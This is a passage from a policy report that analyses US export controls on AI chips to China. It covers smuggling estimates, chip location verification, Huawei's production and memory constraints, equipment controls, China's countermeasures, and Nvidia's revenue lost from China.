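Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the California arrest. Liaw's trial has moved to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026).

Sun's plea makes it much harder to dismiss large-scale smuggling as a rumor. But the alleged scheme began around October 2023, almost two and a half years before the government brought charges. A conviction may deter other smugglers, but it does not recover the chips, which are most valuable in their first few years.

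### Who has to know where a chip goes

Whether a seller has broken the law can depend on what it knew about the final buyer. Nvidia often doesn't deal directly with that buyer, because server makers, cloud companies and resellers come in between. Each company checks its own customer, so Nvidia may know the least about who ends up with its chips.

The November 2026 rule requires exporters, foundries and data centers to do "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks for direct or indirect ownership by people in restricted countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). In practice, a seller should also find out what the customer wants the chips for and whether it has a building with enough power to run them.

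Comparing an order with the buyer's apparent needs can help reveal smuggling. In the Super Micro case, a Bangkok firm reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald calculates that these would need more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centers have a few hundred. He finds the same pattern in most of the alleged cases, with a little-known company ordering far more chips than its business seems to need. A seller can spot this without secret intelligence, but it loses a sale if it acts on its doubts. Fortune (2026) describes the government as treating corporate compliance programs as a cure-all.

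BIS is small for the job, with roughly 500 to 600 employees in recent years and a 2025 budget of $191 million, of which CNAS attributes about $55 million to export enforcement. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The White House withheld $20 million of the bureau's money in spring 2025, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*, and then requested $313 million for the following year. For fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million, more than twice the 2025 figure.

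More money for investigations would help most where companies deliberately break the rules. Companies that are confused about the rules need advice, but Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, finds that the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry while it stresses enforcement. The government could also make the supply chain easier to monitor. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certifying chip distributors and requiring them to use approved shipping companies with digital paperwork.

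### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

A chip can also help prove where it is. In the strictest version, a trusted computer sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Someone can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light.

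The method works well in Johor because a computer in nearby Singapore can easily rule out China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometers away. It is harder to use in Hanoi, about 150 kilometers from the Chinese border. The reply there would have to arrive within 1.5 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays can be longer.

A smuggled chip may stop responding. Officials would still know which chip to look for and who sold it, and CNAS argues that this would make enforcement far more efficient. It would also produce much better estimates of smuggling.

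The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism of this kind. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the mechanism, such as location signals or periodic inspections. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, argues that a year is too long and that inspections should be unannounced. The second point is a good one, given that Nvidia's staff could not open some of Megaspeed's boxes even when on site.

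The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Lawmakers wanted to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, and Senator Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, backed all three on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The House's final text contains three export control bills, so the requirement could become law within days.

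Chipmakers objected mainly to the cost and difficulty of the tracking requirements, which the Semiconductor Industry Association called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Yet Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would begin requiring overseas buyers to use location software. The requirement is therefore feasible for Nvidia, though smaller chipmakers may need more time.

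The security objection to location checks is that any function that lets a chip respond to outside queries gives hackers another target. This is a serious concern if the outside party can also shut the chip down. A location check can work without a shutdown function, and engineers can keep it separate from the customer's data. Some banks and governments will still dislike having their servers send reports to an American company.

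Trust is the harder problem. Honest foreign buyers may see tracking as surveillance and choose Chinese chips, which would undermine the goal of keeping them dependent on American technology. The US government would also have to rely on Nvidia's software to check on Nvidia's customers. After the Megaspeed count, officials have good reason to want an independent party to run the checks.

### How much leakage each aim can bear

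Smuggling most easily undermines the goal of keeping chips from China's military, because a weapons laboratory can do useful work with a few hundred. CNAS suggested in 2023 that smuggling should ideally stay in the tens or hundreds of chips a year. Even the lowest estimate for 2024 is far above that. Yang (2026) reports in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that chips have reached universities the United States had specifically tried to cut off. The controls do not keep the chips out, though they may still make military projects slower and more expensive.

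A lead in AI can survive much more smuggling, because the lead depends on each side's total compute. The next table adds Epoch AI's low, middle and high estimates of smuggled compute to China's legal supply of 1.2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The last column shows how long the legal supply alone would have taken to grow by the same amount if it grew 3.3-fold a year, like world compute.

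| Smuggled through 2025 | China's total | Increase | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 24% | 2 months |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 55% | 4 months |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 133% | 8 to 9 months |

By the middle estimate, smuggling has put China's compute about four months ahead of where it would otherwise be. That matters because Chinese models are only three to eight months behind American ones, though the United States would still have several times as much compute. It also affects the safety case for a lead, because each month China gains leaves the United States one month less to spend on caution.

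Who gets the chips also matters. If the roughly 3,200 chips in the central bank filings were all H100s in one building, they could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about a month, but a run the size of Grok 4's would take more than 12 years. Chips scattered among hundreds of small buyers are of limited use for training frontier models, though they can still run finished models. Large developers may be getting some of the chips. Grunewald cites financing filings that indicate Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the filings.

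Smuggling does little harm to American supply, because smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's middle estimate. It also helps keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, since they keep writing software for Nvidia's chips.

The price of smuggled chips is the best guide to how much revenue and leverage the controls can give Washington. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips sell for as much as 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A buyer who can get an H200 legally, even with a 25% duty, therefore has little reason to smuggle one, and the US government can collect the duty. Blackwell chips have no legal route into China, so smugglers can still charge a premium for them. As long as Chinese buyers pay that premium, legal access is worth something to Beijing, and Washington can bargain with it. If the premium disappeared while demand stayed high,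 that would suggest the controls no longer made chips scarce.

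## Chinese-made chips and China's countermeasures

The third premise in the case for denial is that China cannot make enough good chips of its own. Chinese companies that can buy them at home have less need to smuggle them. As with smuggled chips, how many would be enough depends on the aim. China would need to produce almost as much as Nvidia to close the gap in total compute.

### How many chips China makes

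Huawei designs most of China's AI chips and sells them under the name Ascend. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 of these chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. It estimates that the 2026 chips will have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's own output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, also assuming 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, estimated that their total computing power was about 5% of that of Nvidia's chips.

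| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's AI chips | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia's AI chips | 4.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Huawei as a share of Nvidia, by number | 18% | 25% |
| Huawei as a share of Nvidia, by total performance | about 5% | under 4% |

Huawei nearly doubled its production but fell further behind Nvidia, because Nvidia's chips improved faster. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei still beat most forecasts. The Council on Foreign Relations had called 800,000 chips a very aggressive assumption, twice the highest public estimate at the time.

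Other Chinese designers add to the total. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) reports the market research firm IDC's figures for AI chip shipments in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, or 34% of the market, and Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28%. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Each percentage point is about 20,000 chips, so Cambricon shipped roughly 100,000.

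Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the AI compute China produces, which would put the national total for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100 equivalents. By IDC's count, Huawei ships about 60% of the chips from these five Chinese companies. If the others' chips were as powerful as Huawei's, the total would be closer to 1.5 million. Under either assumption, China makes 5% to 6% as much AI compute as Nvidia.

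That is small compared with Nvidia's output but large for China, whose entire legal supply through 2025 was about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. One year's production could also supply ten clusters large enough for a training run like Grok 4's. The premise therefore holds if the aim is to stay far ahead in total compute, but not if it is to deny China enough chips for any one project.

### Foreign parts in Chinese chips

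Much of this output depends on imports. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found a processor made by TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung or SK Hynix. Epoch AI groups the 2026 production by the kind of memory each chip uses. The last column of the next table is based on Epoch's estimate that an Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic as an H100. The 910C accounts for the rest of the total.

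| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supports more than 40% of Huawei's compute output this year, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out before 2027. The share of HBM from each source is uncertain because the smuggling estimate rests partly on unusual revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

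### Lithography and yield

Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to print its finest layers with deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength and cannot print such small features in a single exposure. SMIC instead splits a layer's pattern across several exposures, which takes longer, costs more and makes misalignment more likely. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects no Chinese-made extreme ultraviolet machine to be in use until after 2030, and TSMC to keep its twofold density advantage until then.

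Huawei nonetheless plans to quadruple its chips' performance by late 2028. SMIC's next process improves density by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon into each chip.

More silicon makes yield, the share of chips that work, a bigger problem. A single defect can ruin a die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. If defects fall at random with density D, the share of good dies of area A is

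yield = e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI supposes, for illustration, that 70% of the dies for a Huawei phone processor work. The same defect density gives much lower yields for larger dies:

| Die | Area (mm²) | Share that work |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone processor | 137 | 70% |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 | 35% |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 | 18% |
| Near the largest printable size | 800 | 12% |

SMIC keeps its actual yields secret, and chipmakers can use some defective dies by disabling the faulty part. But the formula explains why Huawei built the 950 from two smaller dies instead of two large ones like those in the 910C, many of which reportedly came from TSMC.

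Huawei wants to start stacking one processor die on top of another in 2030 to get around the density limit, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is trying the technique first on phone chips, which are small and run cool. Nvidia will probably have stacked processors in 2028, made on a much finer process.

### Memory and software

HBM is the tightest limit for now, because China's main producer, CXMT, has only begun to make it in quantity. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will raise the capacity it devotes to HBM from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI breaks down the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM into two factors, the amount of usable memory and the computing power that goes with each gigabyte:

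2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

CXMT's expansion closes most of the memory gap, but Nvidia's faster chips offset much of the gain. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, where the gap shrinks from 71-fold to 32-fold, so its chips will be more useful for running models than for training them.

Analysts disagree about how far behind CXMT is. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts China one generation behind and says CXMT is already shipping the equivalent of HBM3E, which SK Hynix sold in volume in 2024. Epoch AI puts the lag at two generations. Even if Futurum is right about the technology, Huawei would still be short of memory until CXMT can make far more.

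Epoch AI calculates that, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. That would be at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but more than half of Nvidia's 2026 output. China could then develop capabilities that require 2026 levels of compute, even without smuggled chips.

How much of a chip's speed a developer can use depends on the software. Nvidia's CUDA has had far more users and far more debugging than CANN, Huawei's equivalent. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

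This limit is the easiest of the four to overcome without foreign help, because Chinese developers who have no alternative will find CANN's faults and report them. Huawei also links more chips in one system than Nvidia does, and plans to ship a system of 8,192 in late 2026, compared with 72 in Nvidia's rack. But chips at opposite ends of such a system exchange data over shared links that can become congested, and Huawei does not publish figures showing how much congestion slows the chips.

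### Controls on tools, memory and foundries

A limit on finished chips would achieve little if Chinese factories could buy everything they needed to make their own. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore restricted chipmaking equipment along with AI chips. The rule covered Chinese factories that make advanced memory, or logic chips at roughly the 14-nanometer level or better. It also barred Americans from helping such factories without a license. In 2023 the Bureau revised the equipment controls in a separate rule and gave foundries a list of warning signs, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

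BIS did not control HBM exports until December 2024. In the final months before the restriction, Chinese companies bought about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks. A 910C needs eight, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips, before packaging losses. Much of Huawei's production since then has used that stockpile. In 2022, BIS had defended issuing controls without advance notice by warning of this kind of buying.

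Huawei also got processors from TSMC. Epoch AI says Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of 7-nanometer wafers in 2024 through the company Sophgo, which has denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC was supposed to refuse Huawei's designs, but it could not easily tell whose designs it was manufacturing.

The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 dealt with this by reversing the burden of proof, so that an advanced chip counts as controlled unless an exception applies. Besides the exceptions for approved and authorized designers, the Bureau of Industry and Security accepts confirmation from an approved packaging company that the finished product has too few transistors to be a powerful AI chip. The limit was initially 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H100.

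The packaging route let a foundry accept orders from designers that BIS had never examined. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the options for these designers. According to Morrison Foerster, the affected routes now depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. ETNews's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026) reports that the change aims to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies in third countries, and that some fear it will hurt Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies.

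Taiwanese analysts are less worried. SETN's *美祭黃仁勳條款管制出口 7台廠影響一次看* reports that they expect the November rule to create short-term uncertainty but have little effect on TSMC and the packaging company ASE, which already have strong compliance departments. If both accounts are right, the rule may favor TSMC over a smaller rival that has been trying to win new customers.

### Allies and the MATCH Act

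The equipment controls work only if the Netherlands and Japan take part, because ASML and Tokyo Electron would otherwise sell China the equipment that American companies may not. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and since 2023 it has also required licenses for ASML's best deep ultraviolet models. Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its own controls the same year. In return, BIS largely exempted both countries when it extended the foreign direct product rule to equipment in December 2024. BIS gave no such exemption to South Korean HBM or Taiwanese foundry work, so American law restricts them directly.

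The three countries' control lists don't match. Stacked chips need deep vertical holes for their wiring, and Epoch AI notes that the controls cover Lam Research's machines for etching these holes but not Tokyo Electron's. The controls also don't cover the machines that bond one die to another. Besi, a Dutch company, is the leading supplier of one important type of bonding machine, and China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Huawei's choice of LogicFolding makes sense because it can still import many of the tools.

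The MATCH Act, one of three export control measures in the annual defense bill, would push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment. A senior House Republican released the defense bill's text on December 8, 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, told them that negotiators had softened the bill. It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several important tools that companies may now sell to China.

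Such a ban would apply to Dutch and Japanese machines that contain American parts, even if the Dutch and Japanese governments objected. It would close gaps quickly, but it would also turn a cooperative arrangement into a compulsory one and give ASML and Tokyo Electron a reason to design American parts out. For the third premise, though, the MATCH Act may matter more than any limit on AI chips, because the forecasts of Chinese output all assume that SMIC will be limited to its present tools.

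### Did the controls create a competitor?

Jensen Huang says that the controls forced Nvidia to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that he told the Associated Press Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls and was competing "just fine". On this view, the controls are self-defeating because Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei money for research and customers who improve its software. Huawei can eventually do without foreign suppliers and compete with them abroad.

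The sales figures fit the first steps. IDC found that Nvidia's shipments in China fell 44% from a year earlier, or about 530,000 fewer chips over six months. Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, and nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers that IDC follows shipped more than the year before. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion.

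But China had been trying to replace foreign chips for years. It set up a national chip investment fund of about $20 billion in 2014, and a second, larger one in 2019. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, aimed to meet 70% of the country's chip demand from domestic production by 2025. Huawei released its first Ascend training chip in 2019, and SMIC was already making 7-nanometer chips when BIS announced the October 2022 controls. Some of this was a response to earlier American measures, especially those against Huawei, but the first fund and the 2015 plan came before them.

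Chinese chips were also catching up on performance. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 but only three times as fast by 2025. Biren's BR100, a Chinese design from 2022, was briefly said to be the fastest chip on the market. Epoch AI now puts the gap between Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's Ascend 950 at nearly sevenfold and expects it to reach 17.5-fold in 2027. Part of that reversal arises because the newer figures use 4-bit arithmetic, for which Nvidia has added extra capacity, but a widening gap is still the opposite of what the self-defeat argument predicts.

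The Chinese government spent more on its chip industry after 2022. Its third national chip fund, set up in 2024, was about $47 billion, larger than either of the first two. Nobody can tell how much of that Beijing would have spent without the export controls.

The economists Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei compared American and Chinese patents and found that as the two countries' technologies became less connected in a field, Chinese companies produced more patents but became less productive and less valuable. Their data mostly predate the chip controls, but the result suggests that a rise in Chinese patents or spending would not by itself prove that the controls have backfired.

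The best reply to Huang is that more orders do not remove a manufacturing bottleneck. If SMIC and CXMT can together supply 1.5 million chips, orders for three million will raise prices and lengthen the queue, but Huawei will still deliver 1.5 million. As long as Chinese customers want more Ascends than Huawei can make, Huawei has few to export.

This reply is strongest for lithography, where spending has not yet produced a Chinese substitute for ASML's best machines. It is weaker for memory, because CXMT can use revenue from orders to build new production lines within a few years. It is weakest for software, which improves through use. Restrictions on equipment may also create competitors, as the Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own die-bonding machine in March 2026. So far, the controls have increased Huawei's sales much more than its ability to replace Nvidia. Whether that is still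 true in 2030 depends mainly on the equipment controls.

### China's limits on American chips

Huang also leaves out Beijing's part in Nvidia's decline. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security weaknesses in the chip. Nvidia denied building in any. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and in September they told the largest companies to stop ordering the RTX 6000D as well. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had ordered state-funded data centers to use only Chinese chips and to remove foreign chips from projects less than 30% complete.

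The H200 met the same resistance. By the time Trump agreed to its sale, Beijing was encouraging companies to use domestic designs. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) reports that Chinese companies need their own government's approval to import even Nvidia chips that American rules allow. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China.

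IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia chips in six months must therefore be mostly other products. IDC did not specify which ones, or whether the total includes smuggled Blackwell chips such as the B200 and B300. Its figures show that Nvidia is losing the market, but not how much of the loss is due to American controls and how much to Chinese ones.

This policy weakens Chinese AI in the near term, since Chinese developers still choose Nvidia's hardware when they can get it. But it guarantees Huawei customers and deprives Washington of a means of pressure. It also undermines the American aim of keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips, since that requires China to accept the dependence. If the United States lifted its chip controls, Beijing could still keep Nvidia's share of the Chinese market low by refusing import approvals. It probably wouldn't refuse them all, because Huawei cannot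 yet fill the gap.

### Minerals, antitrust and the truce

China has answered several American measures within days. On December 3, 2024, the day after BIS announced the HBM controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. Less than a week later, its market regulator opened an antitrust case against Nvidia over its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. The regulator had approved the purchase on condition that Nvidia keep supplying China on fair terms. In September 2025, during trade talks in Madrid, it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law. American export controls make it hard for any chip company to meet such a supply condition, so the case gives Beijing a penalty it can impose later.

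The largest exchange of restrictions came in the fall of 2025. On September 29, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later, China announced broad new restrictions on rare earths and permanent magnets. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, both sides suspended their measures, as Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) recounts. China also suspended the gallium, germanium and antimony ban for a year, but kept its ban on selling dual-use goods to American military users.

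According to a Bloomberg report cited in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026), an unwritten bargain supported this truce. Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions, and China would keep critical minerals flowing. American officials complained that magnets were arriving too slowly. In early November 2026, BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to January 10, 2027, according to *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (DIGITIMES, 2026). Ten days later, the US government released the remote access rule.

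Beijing objects to that rule on grounds of sovereignty and trade. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction means applying one country's laws to dealings between others. The commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security, interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, and departing from what the two presidents had agreed. It promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

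The complaint about jurisdiction is accurate, since the rule can determine whether a Malaysian company may rent chips to a Chinese customer. But China's suspended rare earth controls had the same reach. They would have required Beijing's permission to ship some goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths between two foreign countries.

China acted more mildly on minerals than its statements suggested. Its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports was due to return on November 28, and it could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. But on November 24 the commerce ministry extended the suspension to January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told the Global Times that this showed "continued goodwill and flexibility".

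The previous suspension lasted a year. The new one lasts two months and ends 17 days after the American suspension of the Affiliates Rule, so Beijing will know whether Washington has renewed its suspension before deciding whether to renew its own. By then it should also know what became of the MATCH Act and the other chip measures in the defense bill. Beijing denounced those measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

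## What lost sales cost American chipmakers

The last premise in the case for denial is that the lead over China is worth what the controls cost. American companies that used to sell AI chips to China bear part of that cost. Their accounts show how much their revenue from China has fallen, but a company loses money on a blocked sale only if nobody else buys the chip.

### Revenue from China

Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2026 is roughly calendar 2025. These figures come from its annual report, as reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*.

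| Fiscal year | Total revenue | Revenue from China and Hong Kong | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% |

Nvidia's Chinese revenue doubled in fiscal 2025, more than two years into the controls, because the company was still allowed to sell the H20. That revenue fell by a fifth the next year, when Washington restricted the H20 and Beijing discouraged companies from buying it.

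The figures are only a rough guide to Chinese demand for AI chips. Nvidia now assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer is headquartered, instead of the country it ships to, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Sales to a Chinese server maker therefore count as Chinese revenue even if it sells its machines in Europe, while chips that reach Alibaba through a Taiwanese server maker count as Taiwanese revenue. The total also includes graphics cards for games. H20 sales to China were under $5 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, so most of the $19.7 billion came from other sales.

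If Chinese customers had kept their 19% share in fiscal 2026 and sales elsewhere had been the same, they would have spent about $47 billion, or $27 billion more than they did. A change in Nvidia's executive pay plan suggests a loss of similar size. The plan's highest revenue goal automatically dropped from $190 billion to $160 billion after the H20 restrictions, The Energy Mag reports. Nvidia's revenue still exceeded the original goal by $26 billion.

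AMD reported Chinese revenue of $5.2 billion in 2022, $3.4 billion in 2023 and $6.2 billion in 2024, when China accounted for 24% of its total revenue. Most of the Chinese revenue probably came from ordinary processors. In 2025, AMD took a charge of about $800 million over the restrictions on its MI308 chip.

### What the H20 and H200 brought in

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in early 2025 before the license requirement stopped shipments, as Nvidia (2025) told investors that May. It had warned of a $5.5 billion charge for unsold chips and parts it had promised to buy, but the final charge was $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials. It sold no H20s to customers based in China from May through July and about $50 million worth in the following three months. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China", according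 to a transcript excerpt on Climateer Invest (2025).

The H200 sold better, but only briefly. In July 2026, six months after the rule allowing case-by-case review, a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of AI chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Larger deliveries began in August, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the H200's generation, through October and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress, who was interim chief executive in Jensen Huang's place in November, did not explain the halt.

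That $2.4 billion was 2% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. At $30,000 a chip, it would equal about 80,000 H200s. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each could buy up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. If all ten had the same allowance, the licenses covered about a million chips, worth $30 billion.

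Reuters reported that around 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. At $30,000 each they would be worth $18 billion, far more than Nvidia has reported in sales, so either the count is too high or Nvidia has not yet booked most of them as revenue. Either way, Washington's controls are not the immediate reason for most of the missing H200 sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could reply that Beijing would be less determined to do without Nvidia if Washington had never cut off the supply.

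### The research-spending argument

The chipmakers' case against the controls has four steps:

1. Lost sales leave American companies with less money for research.
2. Chinese chipmakers win the customers that the Americans give up.
3. Chinese developers stop using Nvidia's software, and eventually developers elsewhere do too.
4. America loses the lead that the controls were meant to protect.

Nvidia's accounts give little support to the claim about research. Its research spending rose 43%, or $5.6 billion, to $18.5 billion in fiscal 2026, according to longform.social, even though the company took the H20 charge that year. The charge was equal to a quarter of that year's research spending.

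A more generous test uses Huang's estimate that China is a $50 billion annual market. Between fiscal 2025 and 2026, Nvidia's revenue grew by $85 billion and its research budget by $5.6 billion, or about 6.5 cents per extra dollar of sales. At that rate, another $50 billion in sales would add $3.3 billion to the research budget, an increase of 18%. Nvidia may be short of engineers or factory capacity, but it could pay for that research without Chinese sales. It reported returning $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks from August through October 2026, one and a half times its research budget for all of fiscal 2026.

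The argument is stronger for smaller companies. AMD spent about $6.5 billion on research in 2024, a quarter of its revenue, so an $800 million charge hurts more. Makers of chipmaking equipment are even more exposed. Applied Materials and Lam Research each got more than a third of their revenue from China in fiscal 2024.

Chinese chipmakers have clearly won customers from Nvidia in China, but Huawei makes too few chips to win many abroad. For now, the lead at risk in the fourth step is mostly in the Chinese market.

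### When a blocked sale costs nothing

The main reply to the chipmakers is that they can sell every chip they make. While that is true, a chip kept from Shanghai goes to Texas or Tokyo at about the same price. Suppose customers outside China want 12 million chips a year and Chinese customers want 2 million. The cost of a complete ban then depends on how many chips Nvidia can make:

| Nvidia's supply | Sales with a ban | Sales without a ban | Sales lost |
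|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 million | 10 million | none |
| 12 million | 12 million | 12 million | none |
| 13 million | 12 million | 13 million | 1 million |
| 14 million or more | 12 million | 14 million | 2 million |

Export controls don't reduce American chipmakers' total sales until supply exceeds demand outside China. The estimates of $27 billion and $30 billion in lost sales for fiscal 2026 are too high because they rest on the assumption that Nvidia could have made chips for China in addition to everything else it sold. In November 2025, cloud companies had no capacity left to rent out and Nvidia's installed chips were fully utilized, according to TrendForce's report on Nvidia's earnings call.

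The reply was still mostly right a year later. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the quarter ending in January 2027, assuming no sales of data center processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That would bring its fiscal 2027 revenue to about $424 billion, nearly double the year before. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to about 75%. TSMC's most advanced lines were full in mid-2026, and Nvidia was reserving supply through the end of the decade, which suggests a shortage more directly than fast growth does.

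The reply is weaker for chips that Nvidia has already built for China. In mid-2025 Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, according to Nvidia (2025). That recovered some of the loss, but few buyers who can get faster chips want the H20. The H200 is much better, but customers were already moving on from its generation, Hopper, in late 2025, when quarterly Hopper sales were down to about $2 billion, according to VectorShift. At that pace, Nvidia would need more than two years to sell $18 billion of H200s elsewhere.

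Older production lines could become another exception. For now the H200 competes with Blackwell chips for TSMC's capacity, but Nvidia's new Rubin chips use a more advanced process. Once most customers have switched to Rubin, TSMC may have spare capacity on the older lines, and H200s made there for China would add to Nvidia's total sales.

A fall in demand for AI would do the most to increase the cost of losing sales in China. Nvidia's supply commitments, its promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. If American cloud companies cut their orders, Nvidia would still owe its suppliers, and access to China would become very valuable. Part of the H20 charge covered such commitments.

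### The New York Fed study

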